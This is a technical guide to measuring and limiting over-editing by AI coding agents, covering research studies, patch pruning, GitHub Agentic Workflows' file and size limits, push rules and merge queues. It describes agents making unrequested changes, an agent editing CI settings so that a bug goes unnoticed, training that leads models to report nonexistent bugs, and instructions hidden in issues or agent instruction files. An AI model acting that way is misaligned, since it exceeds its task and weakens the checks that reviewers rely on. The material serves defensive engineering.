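The share of needed blocks is 1/4, or 25%.

Removing blocks one at a time can mark needed changes as unneeded and unneeded changes as needed. For example, an agent might make both the booking form and the date parser reject impossible dates. The program still rejects them if either check is removed, so the method marks both as unneeded, although the program needs one of them. An agent might also rename a function for no reason, which changes two files. Restoring the old name in only one file breaks the program, so the method marks both blocks as needed.

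### Longer patches, but mostly because of tests

The study covers 7,660 successful runs of the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, using 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. SWE-bench Verified accounts for 6,728 of the runs. The other 932 come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, in which the agent builds new features.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. That figure counts the agents' tests but not the developers', which the benchmark stores separately. Without test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. For code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers.

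The researchers counted all test edits and all unneeded blocks as "extra edits". On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, 58% were code, 26% were tests and 12% were documentation. A team worried about long pull requests should therefore look at what the extra lines contain before restricting them.

Many of the extra tests are worth having. The researchers planted 1,962 bugs in code from 271 of the SWE-bench tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. However, the agents' tests caught only 31% of the bugs in unneeded code, compared with 73% in needed code.

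On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified, and 20% on DeepSWE. The developers' own patches had slightly more, at 14% and 21%. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

The 11% average understates the problem for larger patches. More than half of the agents' patches had only one code block, which is needed by definition because removing it removes the fix. Among patches with at least two code blocks, about 25% of an agent's blocks were unneeded, compared with 27% of a developer's.

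Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from debugging steps, in which the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks as part of the fix. An instruction to delete debugging messages before pushing is harmless, but it would have removed almost none of this code.

The choice of model makes a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of the SWE-bench tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the share of code blocks that were needed tended to be lower for models that solved more tasks (a rank correlation of −0.59), so a team can't assume that a more capable model will make tidier changes.

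### What the unneeded code does

If the tests pass without a block of code, the block may be unnecessary or the tests may be incomplete. For example, a correct check that rejects 31 February counts as unnecessary if no test uses an impossible date.

To tell these cases apart, the researchers had a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The model saw the issue and the block, but not the task's tests or the developer's patch. The researchers ran each script on the agent's version, on the same version without the block, and on the developer's version. They did this for 3,559 of the unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified:

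| Result | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves like the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| The developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Some scripts match one version and some the other | 133 | 3.7% |
| The developer's version matches neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| Removing the block changes nothing the scripts can detect | 408 | 11.5% |

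The first four rows together show that 89% of the unneeded blocks changed how the program behaves. Not all of these changes were necessarily harmful. In the first row, the developer made the same change, so the code was probably right and the tests didn't check for it. The 1,586 blocks in the second row are more worrying, because each one changed the program in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required. They make up about 10% of all the code blocks in the agents' patches, and a reviewer can't safely skim them.

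The researchers then used these results in a stricter measure, which also counts a block as needed if it makes the same change in behaviour as the developer's patch. This reverses the comparison between agents and developers:

| A code block is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| The tests fail without it, or it matches the developer's behaviour | 92.5% | 97.0% |
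| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

On the second measure, 12 of the 18 models do significantly worse than the developers and none does better.

The second measure favours developers by design, because it counts everything in the developer's own patch as needed, including additions nobody asked for. An agent's unrequested addition counts as needed only if the developer made the same one. The first measure is also flawed, because it penalises anyone who handles cases that the tests don't cover. The study therefore can't show whether agents over-edit more than people do.

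### Studies that find more over-editing

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found a much bigger problem. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, averaging about ten lines, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. One function needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

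To measure the excess, the researchers counted tokens, which here are the names, operators and punctuation marks in the code. They divided the number of token edits by the length of the longer version of the function, then subtracted the same figure for the smallest fix. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, the smallest fix replaces one of them, and the model replaces 21. The excess is

21/100 − 1/100 = 0.20.

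The average across 50 model configurations was 0.195, so a typical repair changed about a fifth of the function for no clear reason. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07 and fixed 92% of the bugs. GPT-5.5 made larger edits, scoring 0.30, but fixed only 81%.

Large edits aren't always bad. When an annotator checked 100 successful repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. The researchers also used a model to sort 530 of the largest repairs into types, which could overlap. The model classified 64% as adding broad defensive checks, 63% as solving the whole problem again instead of patching the fault, and 35% as changing what the function returned or its effects elsewhere. The last type is the most dangerous, because other code may depend on the old behaviour.

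Luo and colleagues studied larger tasks. They compared successful patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025 with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more.

This looks similar to the 2.33 in the Microsoft study, but tests explain much less of the excess. The median system edited tests or left behind scripts in only seven of its solved tasks, while 81.5% of the patches in the Microsoft study edited a test file. One system, Trae, made no such changes and still changed 98% more lines than the developers did. In these older systems, much of the excess must have been in the fix or its documentation.

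Part of the gap could come from how the studies average their results. Suppose an agent and a developer each change 10 lines in nine tasks. In a tenth task, the developer changes one line and the agent changes 11. Luo and colleagues calculate the ratio for each task and then take the average, which here would be

(9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2.0,

or 100% more. The Microsoft study's figure for code compares the totals, 101 lines and 91, which would be only 11% more. Averaging the ratios gives a lot of weight to one-line fixes, where even a modest patch looks enormous. The newer models and different agent software in the Microsoft study probably account for some of the gap too.

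The three studies also have different ideas of what counts as excess:

| Study | Compares the patch with | Counts as excess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The smallest known fix | Every additional token edit | Penalises valid alternative fixes |
| Luo and colleagues | The developer's patch | Every additional changed line | Treats useful and useless lines alike |
| Goel and colleagues | The same patch without one block | Blocks the tests don't need | Misses waste inside a needed block |

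Because of the last weakness, the same patch can get very different results. If GPT-5.4's 60 lines formed a single block, removing it would bring back the bug, so the Microsoft method would score the patch at 100%. The method finds blocks that someone could delete, but not needed blocks that should have been much shorter.

Measures based on proportions also hide the absolute size of a change. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) points out that changing one line out of three gives the same ratio as changing 10 out of 30, although the second takes more work to review. A project should therefore look at both the proportion and the number of lines changed.

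Evidence from ordinary pull requests seems to suggest the opposite. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people, and the agents' pull requests tended to change fewer lines and files. But the two groups were working on different tasks, and people may well give agents the smaller ones. If an agent uses 20 lines for a three-line task, its pull request is still smaller than a person's 200-line feature, so size alone doesn't show whether an agent changed more than the task required.

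### Asking for a small change

The easiest way to reduce unnecessary changes is to tell the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues gave each model the same request twice, once ending with "Fix and complete my function" and once adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The added instruction reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, about a third, and the excess fell in all 50 configurations. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5, one of the heavier over-editors, nearly halved its excess.

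More specific wording may work better still. With one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers compared several versions:

| Instruction | Excess | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

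A three-line limit suits this experiment, in which no fix needed more than two lines. In a real project, an agent with such a limit might leave a larger bug half fixed.

Luo and colleagues found no such benefit on full repositories. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small patches changed 209% more lines than developers did, those whose prompts only hinted at it changed 50% more, and those with no such instruction changed 191% more. However, the systems also differed in their models and in how they searched and edited the code. A team may have added the instruction because its system was already producing huge patches. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the prompt.

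Nobody has yet run that experiment on the Microsoft study's tasks. The researchers planned one but dropped it. A short instruction is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add. The booking project could replace rule 4 with something more concrete: "Make the smallest change that fixes the issue. If you notice other problems, list them in the summary and leave the code alone."

Model developers can also train for smaller edits. According to *PreciseCoder* (2026), training that rewards a model only for passing unit tests raises its success rate but also makes it rewrite correct code and report bugs that don't exist. Adding a reward for precise edits made the edits 63% to 71% smaller on the harder bugs. Most software teams can't retrain their models, but they can measure over-editing when they choose one.

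### Cutting the patch afterwards

A project can also let the agent finish and then remove unneeded code from its patch. Goel and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In a self-audit, they asked the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related one, to justify each block and drop any it couldn't justify. In test-based pruning, a program removed each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Neither method used the benchmark's hidden tests, which a real project wouldn't have.

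The researchers judged the results by the stricter measure, which treats a block as needed if it matches the developer's behaviour:

| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | 66% | 46% |
| Share of unneeded blocks that it removed (recall) | 36% | 67% |
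| Patches that still worked | 98% | 89% |

Pruning found nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that no available test checked. In the booking project, for example, pruning would delete a correct check for 31 February if the agent had not written a test for it.

The 89% figure also overstates how safe pruning is. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one code block, which the program never removes, so the roughly 270 patches that stopped working must have come from the other 1,027. Pruning therefore broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed. Removing only the blocks that both methods rejected kept 98% of patches working, but its precision was 68%, hardly better than that of the self-audit alone.

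Stopping the agent earlier doesn't avoid much unneeded code either. The researchers took patches that agents had kept editing after their own tests first passed, and reverted them to the version that first passed. This removed only 2% of the code blocks, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

A third approach uses a separate model to rewrite the patch. Luo and colleagues trained one on pairs of long and short patches, then applied it to patches from four agent systems. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and the rewritten ones changed 4% more. The number of solved tasks changed little for three systems and rose by 24 for the fourth. However, for Moatless, one of the three, the rewriting broke 28 working patches and repaired 24 faulty ones. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet rewrote the patches without special training, the number of solved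 tasks fell by 29 to 44 for each system.

The booking project should start with the self-audit, since it needs no extra software and rarely breaks a patch. The agent should do it before the final run of the six checks, so that they cover the shortened patch. For pruning, it would be better for a program to list the blocks that no test needs than to delete them automatically. The reviewer could then ask for a test or a deletion.

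### When a reviewing agent enlarges the patch

Adding a second agent to review the first one's work can make over-editing worse. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a system in which one agent writes the code, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review before the first agent edits anything. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the share of solved tasks from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

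One of the failures came from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The issue asked for a new option, `header_rows`, in the code that writes tables in a text format. An agent working alone added it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In the three-agent system, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the issue. The system's first agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests.

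Qiu and Gill consider both additions unnecessary and treat the case as scope creep. They don't report removing the additions and rerunning the tests, so a fault elsewhere in the patch may have caused the failure. The sequence is still familiar from human code review, where a reasonable "what if" leads to work nobody requested.

Review also made a patch smaller in matplotlib, a plotting library. Clearing a chart erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The agent working alone wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards, and its patch failed. In the three-agent system, the critic noticed that the reviewer was looking in the wrong place. The system then found the code that erased the settings and corrected it in about 20 lines, and this patch passed.

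Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common, but they suggest that a reviewing agent should have the text of the issue and say, for each change it proposes, whether the issue requires it. Changes the issue doesn't require can become new issues. A limit on patch size would probably not have caught the astropy case, since the failed version was only eight lines longer than the one that worked.

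## Limits on which files and how many lines a change may touch

Rule 4 in the booking project's rules file bans changes unrelated to the issue. To turn it into a gate, the project has to replace "unrelated" with limits a program can check, such as a list of permitted files or a cap on changed lines.

### FrontierCode's three tests of scope

The clearest published definition of such limits comes from FrontierCode, the benchmark built on maintainers' merge criteria. Lu and colleagues describe three kinds of test. The last column applies them to issue 142:

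| Test | What it can limit | Possible limit for issue 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Which files the change may touch, may not touch or must delete | Only `src/dates.ts` and files in `tests/` |
| Size | Changed lines, net growth in lines, or number of files | At most 40 changed lines in `src/` |
| Semantic | Where in a file the change is, or what kind of change it is | In `src/dates.ts`, only `parseDate` changes |

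Like the benchmark's other criteria, each limit can be a blocker or a non-blocker.

Different measures of size catch different problems. When GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a one-line bug, it changed 65 lines and the function grew by 55. A rewrite that replaces 60 working lines with 60 new ones changes 120 lines but doesn't make the function longer, so a limit on growth alone would allow it.

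The file and size tests are fast and always give the same answer for the same diff. The semantic test uses a language model to read the diff. A parser could check whether every edit is inside `parseDate`, but deciding whether an edit there repairs the function or needlessly rewrites it takes judgement. The model can get this wrong, and FrontierCode's published error rates cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how reliable this test is.

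FrontierCode's maintainers also know a good solution before they set the limits, so they can permit the files it needs. Someone who assigns issue 142 to an agent has to guess which files to permit.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the limits

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the job that pushes the agent's changes first checks their files and size. The tool's designers assume that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't", according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). For issue 142, the process would be:

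1. The agent commits its changes in its own workspace, with read-only access to the repository.
2. When the agent asks for a pull request, a small server next to it writes the request to a file instead of sending it to GitHub. The tool exports the agent's commits as a patch, a text file that contains every line added or removed since the agent started.
3. The agent's job ends. GitHub stores the request and the patch.
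4. A second job, which has permission to write to the repository, downloads them. It counts the files, measures the patch and compares each file's path with the team's lists.
5. If the patch satisfies the rules, the second job pushes the changes and opens the pull request.

By default, the tool now transfers commits as a Git bundle, which preserves merges and authors' names, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*. It still produces a patch so that the second job can check the files.

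GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that write credentials exist only in the second job. So an agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in an issue can hand over a bad patch, but it can't push the patch or switch off the checks.

The limits are part of the workflow's settings. The tool computes a fingerprint of these settings when the team compiles the workflow, and checks it before each run to detect tampering. Someone who can change the workflow in the repository can still loosen the limits, so the specification also recommends branch protection and code review.

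### Permitted and protected files

A team can give the second job a list of permitted files, `allowed-files`. The job rejects any patch that touches a file outside the list, even ordinary source code. The setting is off by default.

The list of protected files is on by default. GitHub includes these kinds of file:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Dependency lists | `package.json`, `package-lock.json`, `pyproject.toml`, `go.mod` |
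| CI and repository settings | Everything in `.github/`, and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot |
| Agent instructions | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` |
| Code ownership | `CODEOWNERS`, which determines who has to review which files |
| Main documentation | `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `SECURITY.md` |

Most of these files affect more than the current change. A dependency list determines whose code the project installs. CI configuration determines what the required checks test and can expose workflow secrets. An edit to AGENTS.md affects every later session, and agents often read the README as context too. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names agents' instruction files among the places where attackers can hide instructions. The guidance lists blocking agents from writing to configuration files, wherever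 they are stored, as mandatory.

The default list omits some files that affect the checks, such as the project's tests and `tsconfig.json`, which sets how strict the type checker is. The booking project can keep `tsconfig.json` out of agents' patches by leaving it off the permitted list, but it has to permit test files because a good fix for issue 142 adds a test.

The team also chooses what happens when a patch touches a protected file:

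| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| `request-review` (default) | The job opens the pull request with a warning and submits a review that requests changes |
| `fallback-to-issue` | The job opens an issue instead of a pull request, and a person decides what to do |
| `blocked` | The job refuses the patch and reports an error |
| `allowed` | The job treats the file like any other |

Earlier in 2026 the default was `blocked`. The new default is more convenient, but it relies on someone to read the warning. On a branch that requires reviews, a review that requests changes normally prevents the merge, but anyone with write access can dismiss it. The job may also fail to submit the review if the same bot opened the pull request. The tool doesn't turn on automatic merging in either case, so a person makes the final decision.

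### Blocking pushes by path

These lists apply only to agents that run inside Agentic Workflows. For other agents, a project can use GitHub's push rules, which became generally available in September 2024. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) suggests using them to limit changes to workflow files.

A rule called "Restrict file paths" holds up to 200 patterns. If a commit changes a matching file, GitHub rejects the push. The booking project could use this pattern to protect its CI configuration:

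```
.github/**/*
```

GitHub offers push rules only for private and internal repositories, on its paid plans for organisations. They apply to every push to the repository or its forks, whatever the branch, so the pattern above would stop people as well as agents from editing the CI files. As with the branch rules, the project would have to exempt the developers' team.

In August 2026, GitHub began a public preview that lets push rules exempt particular paths. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) gives the example of banning JAR files, a format for packaged Java programs, everywhere except in one build tool's folder. Previously, a team that needed such an exception had to relax the rule for everyone or enforce it outside GitHub.

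A push rule takes effect earlier than a required check. If an agent pushes an edited workflow file, GitHub may run it before anyone has looked at it. A push rule that rejects the push prevents the edited workflow from running.

GitHub's "Restrict file size" push rule limits how big each file can be, not how much of it a commit can change. With a limit of 1 MB, GitHub would reject a 2 MB photograph but accept a complete rewrite of a 20 KB source file.

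### Four files from issue 142

Suppose the agent's patch for issue 142 changes four files:

| File | Edit |
|---|---|
| `src/dates.ts` | Makes `parseDate` read the day first, and rewrites `formatTime`, which already worked |
| `tests/dates.test.ts` | Tests that 03/04/2026 means 3 April |
| `package.json` | Adds a shortcut command for running only the date tests |
| `.github/workflows/ci.yml` | Runs the tests in Universal Time instead of New York time |

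The last edit is the most dangerous because it would hide the time zone bug that makes a booking for 3 April appear on 2 April. The agent may have made the edit only to match CI to its own workspace, but the real service would still run in New York time, so customers would find the bug.

The team permits only `src/**` and `tests/**`, keeps the default list of protected files, and has a push rule for `.github/**/*`. Each rule gives these results:

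| File | Permitted files | Protected files | Push rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/dates.ts` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `tests/dates.test.ts` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `package.json` | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| `.github/workflows/ci.yml` | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The second job rejects the whole patch, including the correct date fix, because two of the files are not on the permitted list. The agent has to produce a new patch without those two files.

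Without a list of permitted files, the default setting for protected files would allow a pull request with a warning. But the job's built-in credential can't write to the workflow folder, so a team that wants agents to edit workflows has to grant a separate permission through a GitHub App. Without that permission, the push should fail, and by default the job then opens an issue.

The `excluded-files` setting drops chosen files from the patch and keeps the rest. If the team excluded `package.json` and the CI file, the fix and its test would still go through. This is convenient for files that the agent never needs to change, but it can break a fix. For example, if the agent adds a date library and the tool drops the updated lock file, the install check fails.

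The needless rewrite of `formatTime` passes all three rules in the table because they depend on file names, and the agent has to change `src/dates.ts` to fix the bug. A size limit might not help either. If the fix changes four lines and the rewrite changes 20, the total of 24 is under the limit of 40.

FrontierCode's semantic test could catch the rewrite of `formatTime`, because that function is outside `parseDate`. If the agent had instead added unnecessary input checks to `parseDate`, the change would also pass a test that looks only at where edits were made. The model would have to judge whether each check belonged there, and a reviewer would still need to read the function.

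### Why the default caps don't keep changes small

Agentic Workflows limits a new pull request to 100 files and a patch of 4,096 KB. The patch size limit was 1,024 KB earlier in 2026. Teams can raise or lower both limits.

These caps stop accidents, such as an agent that commits the thousands of files in the folder of installed packages. They have almost no effect on ordinary over-editing. Suppose the booking project has 80 source files with 150 lines each, and an agent rewrites every line. The patch removes 12,000 lines and adds 12,000. At 40 bytes per line, its size is about

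24,000 × 40 / 1,024 ≈ 938 KB.

An agent could therefore rewrite the entire project without reaching the current limits or even the old one.

Typical pull requests are far smaller than the cap of 100 files. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) measured pull requests that changed infrastructure code, which describes a project's servers and networks. The medians were 71 lines and four files for people, 247 lines and seven files for agents identified as such, and 302 lines and eight files for agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed.

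A much lower cap would stop a lot of good work. A 300-line limit would have blocked at least half of the undisclosed agents' pull requests, yet maintainers merged 87.4% of all pull requests in this group. Even if every unmerged pull request was over the limit, roughly three-quarters of the oversized ones must have been merged. It is therefore more reasonable to ask a person to look at an oversized change than to reject it automatically.

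The booking project could set its own cap with a script in a required check:

```
# needs the full history, including origin/main
base=$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)
git diff --numstat "$base" HEAD -- src |
  awk '{ files++; lines += $1 + $2 }
       END { exit (files > 3 || lines > 40) }'
```

The script counts the lines that the branch adds and removes in `src/`, and fails if there are more than 40 or they span more than three files. It ignores the tests, since a cap on total length would discourage the agent from writing useful ones. The team should keep the script somewhere the agent can't edit it, such as the separate repository for required workflows. The team can choose both limits by measuring its recent bug fixes.

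The script compares the whole branch with main every time, so it also catches a pull request that grows too large over several pushes. The built-in size cap can miss this. When an agent updates an existing pull request, Agentic Workflows measures only what is new since the last push, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). This avoids rejecting a small correction because the pull request was already large, but it also lets the pull request keep growing as long as each push stays under the cap.

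### When the limits block good work

Strict limits can stop an agent from doing the job properly. The best fix for issue 142 might use a well-tested date library, which requires changes to `package.json` and the lock file. If the agent can't change those files, it may write its own date code, leaving the team with more code to review and maintain. If the cancellation page has its own copy of the faulty parser, an agent allowed to change only `src/dates.ts` has to leave that copy broken.

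Even edits to CI configuration are often legitimate. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests from 2025 as Ehsani and colleagues. About 7% of them (2,383) changed CI files. Maintainers merged 67.8% of these, compared with 71.8% of the rest, so a complete ban on CI edits would have blocked 1,615 changes that maintainers accepted.

Ghaleb also found that CI runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the pull request changed the CI files (75.6% and 74.9%), and suggests that most such changes may not need extra scrutiny. These rates are weak evidence for that, since a workflow that tests less is more likely to succeed. The time zone edit in the booking project would count as a success.

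A team can avoid many of these conflicts by setting limits for each task. In Agentic Workflows, every recurring task has its own settings, so a workflow that updates outside packages can have the opposite permissions from one that fixes bugs:

```
create-pull-request:
  allowed-files:
    - package.json
    - package-lock.json
  protected-files:
    policy: blocked
    exclude:
      - package.json
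      - package-lock.json
```

The `exclude` list removes the two files from the protected set, and the permitted list stops the agent from changing any others. (`exclude` allows changes to a file, while the similarly named `excluded-files` drops them.) For a bug fix, the team could permit all of `src/` and `tests/`. The agent could then repair the cancellation page too, but it could also make more unrelated edits.

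Another option is to split the work. One pull request adds the date library, and once a person has approved it, a second one fixes the parser. A wider refactoring, such as merging the two copies of the parser before correcting it, can be split off in the same way. Splitting takes longer, and the first pull request has little value if nobody finishes the second. But each one is easier to review, and if the new library causes trouble, the history shows when it was added.

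The team can also let a person approve the exception. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (February 2026) announced a rule that requires approval from chosen teams when a pull request changes certain files. The booking project could apply it to `package.json` and the lock file, so that an agent would need approval to add any library it proposes.

Asking for approval too often weakens this protection. NVIDIA warns that people who constantly have to approve an agent's actions may start approving them without looking. If an agent opens 100 pull requests a week and seven of them change CI files, a maintainer can read those seven carefully. If the cap is so low that 50 of them need an exception, the maintainer would probably start skimming.

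## Keeping a branch in step with the main branch

A change can satisfy every limit on files and size and still break main, because main may have changed since the agent started work. Rule 3 in the booking project's rules file therefore requires the agent to keep its branch up to date with main.

### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a developer renames the function `parseDate` to `parseBookingDate` and updates every call to it. At the same time, an agent adds an arrivals page that calls `parseDate`. All six checks pass on the developer's branch, where nothing uses the old name any more, and on the agent's branch, where the old name still exists.

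The two branches changed different lines, so Git merges both without a conflict. Main now has a page that calls a missing function, and the type check fails. It also fails on every new branch created from main, including those of agents that worked on neither change.

This is a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge cleanly and each pass alone but fail together. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) divides such conflicts into two layers. In a build conflict, like the one above, the merged code fails to compile or fails a static check. In the deeper layer, the code builds but behaves wrongly. For example, one change might store a booking's length in minutes instead of hours, while another adds an invoice that multiplies the length by the hourly price. The type check passes because both lengths are numbers, and customers get bills 60 times too high.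 Only a test that makes a booking and checks its invoice, run on the combined code, would catch this.

### Strict and loose checks

GitHub's required checks can be strict or loose. The strict setting, "Require branches to be up to date before merging", blocks a pull request if main has commits that its branch lacks. GitHub describes this setting as the default. The loose setting allows a merge even if the checks passed with an older version of main.

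In the example, the developer merges the rename first. With the loose setting, the agent's pull request still has its passing results from that morning, so someone can merge it and break main. GitHub's trial merge doesn't prevent this, because it used main as it was when the checks started. With the strict setting, the agent has to bring the rename into its branch before anyone can merge the pull request. The checks run again, the type check fails, and the agent corrects the name.

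GitHub originally offered only the strict version. When it added the loose version, GitHub (2016) acknowledged that the extra runs under the strict version could burden teams that merge many changes.

An agent can count the commits its branch lacks:

```
git fetch origin
git rev-list --count HEAD..origin/main     # 0 means level with main
```

The answer can be out of date a minute later, so the agent should run this before its final local checks, and the platform should enforce the rule when someone merges.

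### Merging main in or rebasing

One of the two ways to bring a branch up to date is `git merge origin/main`, which adds one commit that joins main's new work to the branch. The branch's earlier commits don't change, so the agent can push the result normally.

`git rebase origin/main` reapplies the branch's commits on top of the newest main. The history becomes a straight line, but the reapplied commits are copies with new IDs, so the agent has to force-push them. If a reviewer has pushed a correction to the branch and the agent hasn't fetched it, the force push can remove the correction.

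Merging is usually the better choice for agents, since it doesn't require permission to force-push. It adds merge commits to the branch, but a project can keep them out of main by squashing each pull request into one commit.

Both methods can also take up a reviewer's time. If a project dismisses outdated approvals, updating the branch can cancel an approval, and someone has to approve the work again.

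In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the main branch can change after the agent starts and before a separate job opens the pull request. GitHub explains that this job fetches the latest main and tries to apply the agent's patch to it. If the patch applies cleanly, the new branch starts from the current main. If it conflicts, the job applies the patch to the commit where the agent started, and the pull request shows the conflicts for a person to resolve.

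A patch that applies cleanly can still call a function that has since been renamed. By then the agent has finished, and its local checks never ran on the combined code, so CI has to catch the error. The `update-branch` setting can merge main into the branch later, when the workflow updates the pull request. If that merge conflicts, the workflow only logs a warning and carries on, so a project that wants up-to-date branches still needs the strict setting.

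### What it costs to keep 20 branches up to date

Suppose 20 pull requests are ready, all of them good, and the project uses the strict setting. CI runs once on each, and the first one merges. The other 19 are now out of date. If the team updates and reruns all of them after every merge, it needs

20 + 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 runs.

Most of these runs are wasted, because each merge makes all the remaining results out of date again. The team could instead update only the next pull request, which takes 20 + 19 = 39 runs. But then each pull request has to wait for the one before it to merge. If CI takes 10 minutes, the last pull request merges 190 minutes after the first.

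More servers wouldn't help, because each run can start only after the previous merge. When GitHub announced its merge queue, it mentioned projects whose checks take 30 minutes or more. With the strict setting, such a project can merge at most two changes an hour, or 48 a day. The loose setting has no such limit and needs only the first 20 runs, but it leaves the combination untested.

### How a merge queue works

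A merge queue tests the waiting changes in the combinations in which they will reach main, without waiting for each merge before starting the next test. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the process, which is roughly this:

1. A pull request passes its required checks on its own branch. Someone with write access adds it to the queue, behind those already there. Its branch doesn't have to be up to date.
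2. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main, every change ahead in the queue, and the new change.
3. CI runs the required checks on several temporary branches at once.
4. If the checks pass, GitHub merges the changes in order.
5. If a change fails or causes a conflict, GitHub removes it from the queue and builds new temporary branches for the changes behind it.

With the rename at the front of the queue, the first round would look like this:

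| Change | Temporary branch contains | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| A: renames `parseDate` | main + A | Pass |
| B: adds the arrivals page | main + A + B | Fail |
| C: corrects the opening hours | main + A + B + C | Fail |

GitHub merges A and removes B. C failed only because its branch included B, so GitHub tests C again on main + A, where it passes. B goes back to the agent, which can now detect that the old name is missing.

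The test of C was speculative because it assumed that B would pass. When such guesses are right, the queue saves a lot of time. The 20 good changes from earlier would each need two runs, one on their own branch and one in the queue. The total of 40 is one more than with the slow method, but the 20 queue runs can happen at the same time, so everything could merge after about 10 minutes instead of 190.

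Failures reduce the benefit. If each change has a 5% chance of failing in the queue, the first test of the twentieth change is useful only if all 19 ahead of it pass, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 38%. The average number of changes that merge before the first failure is at most

0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 0.95<sup>3</sup> + … = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19,

however long the queue is. With a 20% failure rate, the limit falls to four. Everything behind the failure then needs a new run.

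The booking project would have to change its CI file before turning the queue on. Its workflow starts only for pull requests, so it would ignore the temporary branches, and the queue would wait for results that never arrive. The file needs a second trigger:

```
on:
  pull_request:
  merge_group:
```

The team should also leave the setting "Only merge non-failing pull requests" on. If it is off, GitHub can merge a group in which an earlier change failed, as long as the last one passed. GitHub suggests turning it off when tests fail intermittently, but this has the same drawback as accepting a change if any one of several reruns passes.

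A team can move an urgent fix to the front of the merge queue, but this forces GitHub to rebuild every test in progress. Doing it often slows the queue for everyone.

### Testing several changes in one run

A queue can also save runs by testing a whole batch of changes together. If each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, a batch of eight passes with probability

0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 66%.

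In that case one run is enough for all eight. If the batch fails, the queue can split it into two groups of four, test each group, and keep splitting the groups that fail until it finds the faulty change. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the failure rate:

| Chance that each change fails | Batch of eight passes | Average runs for the eight changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 66% | 3.2 |
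| 20% | 17% | 7.9 |

Testing the changes separately would take eight runs. At a 20% failure rate, batching saves almost no runs and delays the good changes while the queue isolates the bad ones.

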